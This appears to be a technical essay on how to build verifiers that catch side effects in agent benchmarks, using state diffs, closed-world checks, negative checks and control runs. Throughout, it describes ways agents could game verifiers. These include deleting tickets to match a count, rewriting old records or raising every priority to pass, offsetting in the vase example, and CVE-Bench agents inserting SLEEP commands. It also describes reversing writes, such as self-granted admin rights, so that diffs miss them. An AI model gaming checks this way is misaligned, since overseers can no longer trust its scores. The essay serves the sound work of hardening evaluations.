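The state at setup is the obvious baseline. The other two are the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing and the state that a reference solution leaves. Researchers compared the setup and do-nothing baselines years before language-model agents worked in databases, while designing penalties to stop trained agents from causing side effects.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first released in 2018 by Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues, describes a problem with penalizing an agent for departures from the starting state. In one of the paper's small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer, who eats it. The penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Amodei and colleagues had already raised the same objection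 to this kind of penalty.

A similar problem occurs in the help desk if an email becomes a ticket during the run. A correct run then ends with 216 tickets, but the verifier checks for 215. An agent trained on this check would get a higher reward by deleting the ticket created from the customer's email.

Comparing with the do-nothing state removes that incentive, since the email would have arrived anyway, but it can create another. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

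One proposal compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of comparing the whole run with doing nothing from the start. Once an agent has taken a vase off a conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back incurs a penalty. A single comparison can miss delayed effects, and catching those requires simulating what happens afterwards.

Their measure of the difference also departs from a count. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline state and R(x, y) a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from x to y, the penalty is the average over all states y of

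max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0).

Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. At a help desk without backups, deleting four old tickets would also bring a large penalty, but the penalty for opening four surplus tickets would be small because the agent could delete them. Comparing the ticket count with the baseline treats changes of −4 and +4 as equally wrong.

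Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed a related penalty in 2019, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the agent a set of additional goals and penalize actions that change how well it could pursue them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is proportional to

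Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also applies when the agent gains ability. An agent that gave itself administrator rights at the help desk could pursue many goals more easily, so it would be penalized even though it had damaged nothing. In small grid worlds, the method produced cautious and effective behavior even with randomly generated goals.

Both penalties are hard to apply to a database because they require estimates of what an agent could achieve from each state. Those estimates are feasible in a small grid but much harder for a help desk with thousands of fields. Counting records only requires checking whether the numbers match what the task's author expected.

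In a test environment, developers can produce the do-nothing state directly, which those researchers could not assume for agents in the real world. Developers start two copies of the help desk, run the agent in one and leave the other alone for the same length of time. If two emails arrive in both, the idle copy ends with 216 tickets and the agent's copy with 217, a difference of 1. Measured from the 214 tickets at setup, the difference would be 3. The method requires the emails to arrive at the same times in both copies, and it doubles the cost of each run.

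Comparing against an idle copy can also reproduce the problem with the vase. Suppose the task is to switch off a job that deletes old tickets, and the job deletes twenty in the idle copy. After a correct run those twenty still exist, so the author should expect 20 more tickets than in the idle copy. If the author expected no difference, the agent could pass only by switching off the job and then deleting the twenty tickets itself.

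The third baseline comes from a reference solution. Developers run it from the same start and require the agent's final counts to match, so they don't have to work out every expected change by hand, including notifications and other automatic records. For each task, Wang and colleagues have one agent write two scripts, one for the starting state and one for the completed state, and run them on two virtual machines. A second agent, which can't see those scripts, writes the reward program. Without this separation, the reward program tended to check how the first agent had built the completed state instead of whether the task was done.

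This baseline is weak because it treats one solution as the standard. If the reference solution sends an unnecessary message, every agent that doesn't send one fails. If a script writes the completed state straight into the database, it may leave out notifications that the application would have created. The two runs must also start from the same state, which even a benchmark may not guarantee. In 27 of Abrich's paired runs on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a browser, the configuration checks failed because the benchmark gave each new task object a fresh serial number. Comparing record counts would avoid this problem unless the number of records also differed.

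For an isolated environment with its background jobs switched off, the state at setup is usually the best baseline because it takes the fewest resources and should match the do-nothing state. Developers can test this match with a no-op run, where they start the task, do nothing for as long as an agent would take, and check that every difference is 0. Running the reference solution then shows which automatic records to expect. If the no-op run reveals changes that developers can't switch off, an idle copy is worth the extra resources.

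### What released environments record

When Gym-Anything's agents build an environment, they must supply an evidence file for each task, containing database queries, checks on files and services, and "baseline counts". The auditing agent uses these counts to confirm that the starting data is there without launching the software. Gym-Anything uses the counts to check the setup rather than to grade runs, although the same counts could serve both purposes.

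The setup scripts save other baselines. The audit requires each task to record its start time and clear any results left by earlier runs. In one example, the agent must repair nine bugs in an Android app. The script stores the start time and a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, for each of the seven files that contain the bugs. Comparing the hashes after the run would show whether the agent changed those files, which a file count can't show.

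The script stores both in the machine's temporary directory, and the audit requires that the agent's account can write to that directory. The agent may still be unable to alter the files, because the setup scripts run with administrator rights and ordinary permissions can protect what they create. Those permissions don't protect the files if the environment also gives the agent's account administrator rights.

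On the project's website, Aggarwal and colleagues give a sample verifier that reads a list of enrolled students and awards 100 points if any of them is called Jane Smith. An agent that enrolled the whole school would also get 100 points. To prevent this, the setup script would have to store the number of students on the course, and the verifier would have to check that the number had risen by exactly one.

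Gym Anything's *propose_and_amplify* guide describes how a coding agent writes five tasks for a piece of software, and a second model then uses them as examples to write 75 more, including the setup scripts and verifiers. The later verifiers may copy the approach used in the first five, whether those count records or check only that a record exists.

Aggarwal and colleagues based their reported scores on a vision-language model that worked through a checklist, rather than on these scripts, because it agreed with human graders more often. On 60 runs, it agreed 93.3% of the time. Verifier programs written by a model agreed only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they failed to parse the data. But the checklist usually wouldn't cover an unrequested record either, because the prompt for writing it allows only items that the task description explicitly requires. A separate list covers cheating,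 such as invented results, but an unrequested record usually doesn't belong there either. The model also sees only a sample of the screenshots, so it could miss a duplicate that appeared briefly.

CUA-Gym's imitation web applications make stored counts less necessary, because their interface lets a program read the whole state of a session and list what changed. A task in Wang's slides also shows why an overall count may be uninformative. The task is about consolidating vendors, and its setup script creates products under two of them, BasicWear and HomeGoods. If the agent has to move twelve products from HomeGoods to BasicWear, the total should not change, so the useful counts are those for each vendor, −12 for HomeGoods and +12 for BasicWear. If HomeGoods also sells products that should stay there, an agent that moves the wrong twelve produces the same counts.

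## Comparing the whole state before and after

If an agent opens the right ticket but also reassigns thirty old ones, the help desk still has the expected 215 tickets and the expected ids. To find those edits, a verifier has to compare the records' contents. A state diff does this for every table and lists each record that appeared, disappeared or changed between two moments.

### How a state diff works

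Agent-Diff, the benchmark of replica workplace services, relies on this method. Pysklo and colleagues copy every table of records immediately before the agent starts and again immediately after it finishes. For each table T, they define three sets:

Δ_add = T_after ∖ T_before

Δ_del = T_before ∖ T_after

Δ_mod = {(e, e′) : e.pk = e′.pk and e ≠ e′}

The third set pairs a record e from the first copy with a record e′ from the second. Here, pk stands for primary key, the value that identifies a record and stays the same when its other fields change. At the help desk, the primary key is the ticket number.

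If the first two formulas compared complete rows, they would also pick up edits, because the old version of an edited ticket exists only in the first copy and the new version only in the second. Pysklo and colleagues' description of the change types avoids this by counting a record as updated if its key is in both copies and at least one other field differs. The program therefore has to match records by key. A ticket number found only in the second copy is an addition, and one found only in the first is a deletion. For each number found in both, the program compares the other fields.

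This makes the frame condition practical to check, because the program compares all 2,140 values in the old tickets and nobody has to write a check for each.

### From a list of changes to a verdict

The diff doesn't show which changes the task required. In Agent-Diff, each task comes with assertions that specify this. An assertion has four parts: the type of change, the table, conditions on the record's fields, and the number of records that should match. For the help desk, it might look like this:

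```
{"diff_type": "added",
 "entity": "tickets",
 "where": {"printer":  {"eq": "Leeds-3"},
           "priority": {"eq": "high"}},
 "expected_count": 1}
```

A second ticket for the same printer would produce two matches, so the assertion would fail. It would also fail if the agent rewrote the old projector ticket, because the diff would list that ticket as updated, not added.

One Agent-Diff task uses Box, a file storage service. The agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. The task's two assertions require that exactly one file with "crisis" in its name has disappeared from the root folder, and that exactly one updated file with "crisis" in its name has the tag "Latin_America". If these were the only checks, an agent that also deleted an unrelated file would pass.

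Agent-Diff prevents this with a closed-world check, which fails a run if any change is not on the list of expected or ignored changes. Let Δ be the whole diff, A the task's assertions and F the fields that the task's author has chosen to ignore. Then

clean = 1 if Δ ∖ cover(A, F) = ∅, and 0 otherwise,

where cover(A, F) is the set of changes that the assertions or the ignored fields account for. A run passes only if clean = 1 and every assertion holds.

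Agent-Diff also reports a partial-credit score, with one point per assertion, but a single unexplained change reduces the task's score to zero. For example, an agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes something unexpectedly scores 0 out of 10.

The closed-world check fails all three of the faulty help-desk runs, including the two that pass a count of all tickets:

| Run | Added | Deleted | Modified | Count of all tickets | Closed-world check |
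|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right ticket | 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Opens a ticket for each of five printers | 5 | 0 | 0 | Fail | Fail |
| Opens five tickets, deletes four old ones | 5 | 4 | 0 | Pass | Fail |
| Opens the right ticket, reassigns thirty old ones | 1 | 0 | 30 | Pass | Fail |

In each faulty run, one new ticket satisfies the assertion, but the diff also contains unexplained changes. The check also works when a database reuses ids, which can cause a comparison of id sets to miss a deletion. If an agent deletes ticket 214 and the next ticket gets the same number, the diff shows ticket 214 as changed, and the run fails.

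### What Agent-Diff's results leave out

Agent-Diff has 224 tasks: 59 on Slack, 60 on Google Calendar, 57 on the project tracker Linear and 48 on Box. The shortest solution to a task takes 5.3 calls to the service on average and 24 at most. About 73% of the tasks involve creating something, 66% updating and 26% deleting, so agents have many opportunities to change the wrong record.

Nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 when they had no documentation for the services. The models lost points both for missing required changes and for making unrequested ones.

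Pysklo and colleagues also had a language model label the errors in 4,032 runs. The 31 error types fall into six groups, such as wrong parameters, faulty reasoning and incomplete execution, but none is for side effects. The closest error type, in the faulty reasoning group, covers altering text that the agent should have preserved or adding unrequested embellishments. The results therefore don't show in how many runs the agent did the whole task but scored zero because of an extra change. Anyone with the run data could count the runs in which every assertion held but clean was 0.

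### Comparing with a golden state

A developer can build the complete database that a correct run should leave, called a golden state, and compare the agent's database with it instead of describing the expected changes. Keren and colleagues explain that τ-bench, a benchmark of shop and airline customer service, produces the golden state with a predefined sequence of correct tool calls.

τ-bench compares the whole final database with the expected one, as Yao and colleagues' water-bottle task shows. An unrelated edit that is still there at the end makes the two differ, so τ-bench detects it. Pysklo and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that τ-bench checks only the target state and would miss an unrelated change. However, the resulting reward of 0 doesn't show whether the agent changed too much or too little.

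*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a newer benchmark of this type with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. Its verifier checks whether the final database differs from the golden state, then reports any differences field by field. These can be wrong values, missing records or extra effects, such as duplicates and changes to unrelated records. Comparing everything takes little compute because the databases for each area contain only 72 to 231 rows.

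Li and colleagues also required each task's verifier to reject any run in which the agent does nothing. Without this rule, an idle agent can pass whenever the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, as happened on τ-bench.

The strongest model on Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its attempts but passed all twenty attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main visible fault. On average across models, 10.3% were wrong state updates, where an agent changed the data but the result didn't meet the task's requirements. This group includes wrong values as well as changes to the wrong record, so it doesn't give a rate for unrequested changes either.

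A golden state and a closed-world diff can express the same requirement. If S₀ is the starting state, S₁ the state after the run and G the golden state, then S₁ = G exactly when Diff(S₀, S₁) = Diff(S₀, G). In practice, they differ in how much variation they allow. A golden state fixes one value for every field, including the wording of the new ticket's description, unless the author excludes that field. An assertion about the diff can require only that the description contains the word "printer".

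New records also complicate a comparison with a golden state. If the help desk assigns random ticket ids, the agent's ticket and the golden ticket will have different ids. Matching by id would then report one missing ticket and one extra ticket, so a correct run would fail.

The verifier can remove the ids of new records and compare the remaining contents, but it still has to count identical copies. If it compares sets, two identical tickets become one element and the duplicate goes unnoticed. Comparing multisets, which keep the number of copies, avoids this. If other records refer to the new ticket by its id, the verifier also has to replace those references with something stable, such as the printer's name.

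### How the ignore list can reopen the gap

Some fields, such as the time a record last changed, differ between two correct runs. Agent-Diff used language models to draft a list of fields to ignore along with each task's assertions, and people reviewed the results. Developers can also find these fields by running the reference solution several times and noting which values differ.

Running the reference solution will usually reveal an ignore list that is too short, because it makes correct runs fail. A list that is too long is harder to notice because correct runs still pass.

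Suppose the help desk automatically assigns each new ticket to whichever technician has the least work. The assignee of the printer ticket then varies between runs, so the author adds "last changed" and "assignee" to the ignore list. An agent opens the right ticket but also reassigns thirty old ones. The diff lists thirty modified tickets, but each differs only in those two fields. The verifier ignores these differences, so clean = 1 and the run passes. Although the verifier compares the entire database, it misses the same edits that a ticket count would miss.

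The author could solve this by ignoring the assignee only on the new ticket and still comparing it on the 214 old ones.

### Several correct outcomes and harmless extras

If the instruction lets the agent assign the ticket to any of three technicians and schedule the repair for either of two days, there are 3 × 2 = 6 correct end states. A golden state matches only one of them. The developer can store all six, but each further choice multiplies the number. If the choices are independent, an assertion can cover all the combinations with two conditions, one for each field.

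A verifier can also compare what a value means for the task. If a hotel guest asks for a room with a king-size bed, the verifier can replace each room number with the room's type before comparing. Any room with a king-size bed then passes, but not one with two single beds.

Some tasks have correct outcomes that differ too much for a whole-state comparison. A customer's complaint might justify either a refund or a replacement, which change different tables. Li and colleagues exclude workflows with several defensible resolutions, and each Thinkingbox task has a single golden state. This keeps verdicts consistent but removes a kind of judgement that real support work often requires.

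Extra changes can also be harmless. An agent might add an unrequested comment to the new ticket, explaining how it identified the printer, and a technician might find it useful. Unless the author predicted the comment and allowed it, the closed-world check gives this run a score of zero, the same as a run that deleted four customer reports.

An agent can easily leave out a comment, and a verifier can't determine on its own which extras are welcome, so this strictness is defensible. But a benchmark that applies the rule partly measures how well agents guess what the author put on the list. A penalty that depends on the type of change would separate the two cases, though the author would have to make more decisions.

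Writing and checking these lists takes more work as the number of tasks grows. Agent-Diff reports a manual review of every assertion set and ignore list. Li and colleagues inspected all 507 Thinkingbox tasks individually and read full runs to find verifiers that were too brittle.

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026) describe the fully deterministic systems behind benchmarks such as τ-bench and AppWorld as costly to build and revise. They propose replacing the database with a simulation in which a language model infers a structured version of the state. The task author still specifies the expected final state but no longer has to build the software. This gives up the main advantage of a diff for detecting side effects, because an unrequested edit appears in the inferred state only if the model includes it, whereas a real database would contain the edit regardless.

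### When the state and the agent's account disagree

A verifier may also receive the agent's trajectory, meaning its messages and tool calls. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must weight each kind of evidence. In this system, a coding agent writes a verifier for a task before anyone has attempted it, without access to a reference solution. For tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the verifier then receives the list of messages and the database as it was before and after the run.

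Veritas instructs the coding agent to check each requirement by comparing states wherever that comparison is sufficient. The verifier may use the trajectory only for things the state can't show, and evidence from the trajectory can't override the state comparison. If neither provides evidence about a requirement, the coding agent must declare it unchecked instead of inventing a test.

The checks run in this order because the trajectory is the easiest evidence to fake. If the help desk agent said it had opened exactly one ticket but the diff showed five, the verifier would disregard the agent's statement.

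Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between the generated verifiers and official verdicts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They counted a missing verdict as an error. On 58 τ²-bench tasks, Veritas scored 0.79. Seven coding agents running the same language model without Veritas's additions scored between 0.16 and 0.73.

This result supports Veritas as a whole more than the rule about state evidence, because Veritas also includes a library of domain rules and a set of principles for writing verifiers. Zhang and colleagues also developed the system on these same tasks. The test provides little evidence about whether verifiers detect side effects. For each task, the verifiers judged an agent's run, the same run without its last database change, and an empty run. The two constructed variants test whether a verifier notices missing work,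 but neither adds an unrequested change.

### What a comparison of two states cannot show

A diff contains only the net changes from a run. If an agent creates a record and later deletes it, the final state matches the initial state, and the diff is empty.

Suppose the help-desk agent opens a ticket for each of the five Leeds printers, then finds out which printer is broken and deletes the other four tickets. The diff shows one new ticket with the right contents, so the run passes. But if the help desk emails a technician about each new ticket, a technician may already be on the way to fix a printer that isn't broken.

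The same applies to any change that the agent reverses. An agent could give itself administrator rights, use them to read restricted tickets and then revoke those rights. In Agent-Diff's version of Slack, agents can post and delete messages. If an agent posts a confidential salary in a public channel and deletes it a minute later, the message table is the same as if the message had never been posted. In a real workplace, colleagues may have read it.

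Some effects are never recorded in the tables. A sent email appears in the diff only if the software stores a copy. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to evaluation, so their replicas don't have to reproduce them. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use a service correctly. But if an agent moves a meeting to the wrong day and then back, a real calendar might email every guest twice, and the replica would show no difference.

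A log of writes records these reversed changes. Each entry can include the time, the account, the table, the record's key, and the values before and after the write. In the run with five tickets, the log contains five creations and four deletions. Replaying the log from the starting state gives the final state, and therefore the diff. The log can't be reconstructed from the diff, because this run and the careful run, which made only one creation, can produce the same diff.

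The list of the agent's tool calls can't replace this log, because a call may fail or change more than its name suggests. Saving a snapshot after every tool call is better, but agents that write code can perform several operations in one call. Agents in Agent-Diff send shell commands, and a single command could post a message and delete it before the next snapshot. The database can avoid both problems by recording each write itself, in storage that the agent can't reach. Emails and other effects outside the database need a similar record when they leave the system.

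A verifier should use the diff to find lasting changes and search the log for writes that do harm even if the agent reverses them, such as granting access rights or messaging a customer. It shouldn't require the log to match one expected sequence, since correct runs can make different writes.

A log of writes also omits what the agent read and what it told the user. In 30 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply, for example to see whether it disclosed confidential information about a hotel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the other 477, an agent can make exactly the right changes, describe them wrongly to the user and still pass.

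## Negative checks: testing for what must not have happened

A negative check fails a run if it finds one particular change that should not have happened, such as a ticket created for the wrong customer, an edit to a protected field or the deletion of a record. It is narrower than a closed-world check, which fails a run for any change that the check's author didn't expect.

A negative check examines the agent's work, but researchers also use "negative" for tests of the verifier. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses "negative cases" for wrong outcomes that a verifier has to reject. A clearer name for this kind of test is a control run, in which developers do the task wrongly on purpose, or do nothing, and confirm that the verifier fails the result.

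### Two negative checks for the help desk

Suppose the help-desk verifier passes a run if a high-priority ticket exists for the broken printer, Leeds-3. To stop agents from opening a ticket for every printer, its author adds a query that counts new tickets for the other four:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tickets
WHERE id > :highest_id_at_setup
  AND printer IN ('Leeds-1', 'Leeds-2', 'Leeds-4', 'Leeds-5');
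-- must return 0
```

The run that opens five tickets now fails, because the query returns 4. But an agent can still pass by rewriting old tickets. It takes five reports of unrelated problems, raises them to high priority and links one to each Leeds printer. One of them satisfies the existence check, and none is new, so the run passes even though it has destroyed five reports.

The author then adds a second query, which compares the old tickets with a copy stored at setup:

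```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tickets_at_setup AS old
LEFT JOIN tickets AS now ON now.id = old.id
WHERE now.id IS NULL
   OR now.printer IS DISTINCT FROM old.printer;
-- must return 0
```

This counts old tickets that the agent deleted or linked to a different printer, so it catches the rewritten reports. But the help desk already had eight tickets about the Leeds printers, two of them about Leeds-3. An agent can raise all eight to high priority without creating, deleting or relinking anything. Both queries then return 0, and the existence check finds a high-priority ticket for Leeds-3, so the agent is again certain to pass without finding out which printer is broken.

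A third query could check that no old ticket's priority has changed. That would catch this exploit, but an agent could still open the right ticket, reassign thirty old ones and pass.

The existence check has to stay, because an agent that does nothing passes both queries.

### Why a list of forbidden changes is incomplete

Let Δ be the changes in a run, R the required changes, I the changes that don't matter, and P the changes that the negative checks forbid. The negative checks pass when Δ ∩ P = ∅, and a closed-world check passes when Δ ⊆ R ∪ I. A change outside R, I and P is one the author didn't think about. The negative checks allow it, but a closed-world check fails the run.

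One rule can forbid many changes. For example, "No old ticket may change" covers all 2,140 values in the old tickets. But the author needs similar rules for new tickets and for every other table, and has to add more whenever a software update adds a table. If the rules covered everything outside R ∪ I, they would amount to a closed-world check.

Missing rules are also hard to notice, as is an ignore list that is too long. The reference solution still passes because it never makes the change the author forgot to forbid.

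### Side-effect queries in EnterpriseOps-Gym

*ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak et al., 2026) uses hand-written queries on a much larger system. Its 1,150 tasks cover areas such as customer service, human resources and IT support, with data in 164 tables. For each task, annotators wrote SQL queries on the final database to check whether the agent reached the goal, whether references between records are valid, whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether it caused other side effects.

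A query that counts broken references, meaning records that point to nothing, is a useful check because it works in any task. For example, one agent created a human resources topic without looking up the available categories, and this query can catch the broken reference that resulted.

Detecting other side effects requires queries written for the specific task, and most tasks have few of them. An average task involves 24.9 tables but has 5.3 checks, so there are probably many tables with no check. The paper works through three tasks with ten checks in total, all of which test for a required change.

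In one of these tasks, an employee of Acme Corp wants the agent to write a guide and attach it to incident INC0000004. Another company in the same database, TechCorp, has an incident with the same number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attached the guide to TechCorp's incident and failed, because the verifier checks for a link to Acme's. But an agent that attached the guide to both incidents would apparently pass that check. A query requiring zero links between the new guide and TechCorp's incident would catch the extra link.

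The benchmark checks more closely for side effects in 30 impossible tasks, where, for example, a policy forbids the request, a user is inactive or the agent lacks a tool. Each task has about ten checks that the agent left no side effects. GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting had the best result, 53.9%, so even this model seems to have made a forbidden change in nearly half of its attempts. The models compared date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

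A closed-world check would suit these 30 tasks better than ten separate queries. No changes are expected, so any difference from the starting database, apart from automatic log entries, should fail the run. The comparison would be practical because Malay and colleagues start every run from a fresh copy of the database.

For the other tasks, the published results don't show how often agents failed a side-effect check. Malay and colleagues report pass rates for only three types of check: task completion, integrity, and compliance with permissions and procedures. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a public leaderboard on a version of the benchmark, still includes unintended side effects in what its queries test.

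### Protected fields in TaskVM

The person who gives an agent a task can also list what the agent must not change. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate applications through the screen. The user specifies which values the agent should set and which facts it must preserve. To postpone a project briefing by a day, for example, the agent must change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a settled flight booking alone.

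A separate model then reads fresh screenshots and decides whether the task is complete. It requires

(S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve),

which means that what the applications display satisfies both the user's targets and the user's protections. The second part consists of negative checks, each confirming that a protected field still has its old value. TaskVM also requires visible evidence that the agent made the intended change, so that an agent can't take credit for something that was already true.

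These protections cover only what the user lists and the screen displays. If the agent also cancelled a hotel booking that the user hadn't thought to protect, both conditions would still hold.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks against two ordinary agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A hidden evaluator with its own checks on protected fields passed 21 of TaskVM's runs, 18 by the agent that worked directly from screenshots, and 17 by the agent that planned first. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

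The results provide little evidence that the protected list itself caused TaskVM's lead. Yang and colleagues saw the planning agent alter neighbouring form fields, but the largest gap was in reaching the required final values, which TaskVM did in 22 runs and the others in 20 and 17. A lead of three or four tasks out of 36 could also be due to chance.

### When a negative check is the better choice

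A closed-world check needs access to the whole state, but TaskVM can read only the screen. Similarly, a company that connects an agent to another firm's software can look up whether a particular booking still exists, but may not be able to copy every table.

A closed-world check also counts other people's changes against the agent. This is a problem in a live help desk, where colleagues open and edit tickets while the agent works. If the software records who made each change, a query can still confirm that the agent's account deleted no tickets.

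Negative checks are useful when a task has too many good outcomes to list. If an agent must merge duplicate tickets and improve their descriptions, the task author can't predict every acceptable description but can require that no customer's contact details change and that every reported fault still has a ticket. Negative checks also let the author fail a run that deletes a customer's report without failing one that adds a helpful comment.

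A closed-world check is the better default in an isolated test database with predictable outcomes. Negative checks can then cover the fields it ignores and search a log of writes for changes that the agent made and then reversed.

### When doing nothing earns a pass

The simplest control run is a no-op run, in which the agent does nothing. Such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35%, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

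The tasks that the idle agent passed are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. The verifier checks that the database is unchanged, so it correctly fails an agent that changes the ticket. But it can't distinguish an agent that looked up the rule and refused from one that never read the request.

It is unclear whether τ-bench's developers have since fixed this. In the version that the checklist examined, the baseline for airline scores is 38% rather than zero.

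According to the checklist, WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has a similar fault. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply as correct. EnterpriseOps-Gym may have this weakness too. If its 30 impossible tasks have only side-effect checks, an agent that does nothing would pass all of them, beating the best model's 53.9%. The effect on the overall score would be small, since these tasks make up 2.6% of the benchmark.

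Removing impossible tasks would stop idle agents from passing, but benchmarks would then no longer test whether agents refuse when they should. The verifier could instead check the reply as well, for instance by requiring the agent to tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable. The task author could also add a request that the agent can fulfil, such as correcting the passenger's phone number. Both an idle agent and one that changed the ticket would then fail.

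### Making sure the task isn't already done

An idle agent can also pass an ordinary task if the starting data already meets the goal. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this when generating training tasks for command-line agents. A language model writes about four tests per task, and a second model checks that every test fails before the agent starts. If a test already passes, the first model repairs it. Cheng and colleagues discard the task if three rounds of repair don't fix the problem.

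Taken literally, this rule also excludes negative checks. A test that checks that the agent has deleted no files passes at the start, because the agent hasn't deleted anything yet. The pipeline would send this correct test back as faulty.

An author can avoid this by combining the two kinds of check in one test, such as one that checks that the agent has written a report and left the original data unchanged. The combined test fails at the start because there is no report. The rule could also apply to the verifier as a whole instead of to each test, as in Szot and colleagues' filter for SynthAPI, which requires only that the complete verifier fail on the untouched database.

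*DAVINCI-TOOL* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a task's goal. It describes a system that generates databases, tasks and verifiers for training agents that use tools. If a task asks for a change that the starting data already contains, the system generates a new target. At the help desk, the system wouldn't ask an agent to set a printer to "in repair" if it already had that status. The rule covers only requested changes, so it still allows checks that something else stayed the same.

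Yuan and colleagues also collect tasks from existing software, and they check these more strictly. One run explores the software and reaches some outcome, and a language model writes a task that asks for it. A second run then attempts the task from the same starting state. If the task changes data, the second run's final state has to match the first's, apart from details such as timestamps that don't affect the task. The first run's final state works much like a golden state, so an extra change in the second run should make that run fail.

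### Testing the verifier with wrong outcomes

A verifier can fail an agent that does nothing and still not check the details of the work. For example, a help-desk verifier that passes any run with a new ticket would fail an agent that creates none, but it would accept a ticket for the wrong printer.

CrossEnv addresses this in tasks that span several services, such as booking a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. Its verification rules have to reject runs that omit an operation or enter a wrong value. In the restaurant task, a control run could leave out the reservation or make it for a time before the flight lands. Yu and colleagues also make sure the starting data contains none of the records the agent has to create.

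CrossEnv then keeps a task only if the reference solution passes and at least two of five attempts by an agent pass. This filters out tasks that are too hard or impossible. It can't detect a lenient verifier, because leniency makes two passes easier to get, so the wrong outcomes have to be used to test for that.

A useful control run is close to the right answer. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on single parts of a web page, such as date pickers and tables, and lists nearby wrong states for each of its 2,910 tasks. In one task, a page has three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter Invoices to show late payments in euros, then click a button to apply the filters. An agent could easily filter the wrong table or fail to click the button.

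The verifier for this task also includes a negative check that Orders and Payouts remain unfiltered. Without it, an agent could pass by filtering all three tables without working out which one the instruction meant, just as the help-desk agent could pass by opening a ticket for every printer.

To test whether a verifier rejects a wrong state, someone has to produce that state and run the verifier on it. Listing the state in a specification isn't enough. Human operators completed every ComponentBench task twice, which helps show that correct outcomes pass but not that wrong ones fail.

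The Agentic Benchmark Checklist describes a faulty verifier in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The verifier looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. Agents could pass by including the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it, and this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. A control run with a SLEEP command that never executes would have exposed the fault.

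### Why a no-op run reveals little about side effects

A no-op run changes nothing (Δ = ∅), so it automatically satisfies the frame condition, Δ ⊆ R ∪ I. A good verifier fails the run only because the required changes are missing, and a verifier that ignores side effects entirely would give the same verdict.

Omitted steps and wrong values have a similar limitation. A ticket for the wrong printer is an unrequested change, but an existence check already fails that run because the right ticket is missing. To test whether a verifier detects side effects, the control run has to complete the task correctly and then do something extra. The table compares a plain existence check, the same check with the query that counts new tickets for the other Leeds printers, and a closed-world check:

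| Control run | Existence check | With the query | Closed-world check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the ticket with low priority | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Opens a ticket for the wrong printer | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the right ticket and one for another Leeds printer | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the right ticket twice | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Opens the right ticket and reassigns an old one | Pass | Pass | Fail |

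The verifiers give different results only on runs that include the right ticket. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires verifiers to check irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, so that they detect changes outside the task. A no-op run can't show whether a verifier meets this requirement.

Developers who have a reference solution can easily produce test runs with an unrequested change by adding one extra write to the solution. They don't have to think of every possible side effect themselves, because a program can pick a table at random and add, delete or edit a record in it. If the reference solution passes both alone and with the extra write, a person has to decide whether the verifier missed a side effect or the author meant to ignore that change.

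## Checking that the output is right and not merely present

Suppose a user in Leeds reports that a printer jams on every page. The help-desk agent opens one high-priority ticket for the right printer, Leeds-3, but leaves the description empty. The number of tickets rises from 214 to 215, as expected. The existence check finds the ticket, and the closed-world check finds no other change. The run passes, although the technician who receives the ticket can't tell what is wrong.

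An output-fidelity check tests whether a record, file or answer has the right content, not just whether it exists. The check needs something to compare the content with. Task authors can set the right value in advance, calculate it from other data, look it up in the final database, or have a language model judge the text.

### Comparing field values and types

The simplest method is to compare each field with an expected value. For the help desk, three conditions would do:

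```
new_ticket.printer  == "Leeds-3"
new_ticket.priority == "high"
"jam" in new_ticket.description.lower()
```

The third condition fails the empty ticket, though it would pass a description that consisted only of the word "jam".

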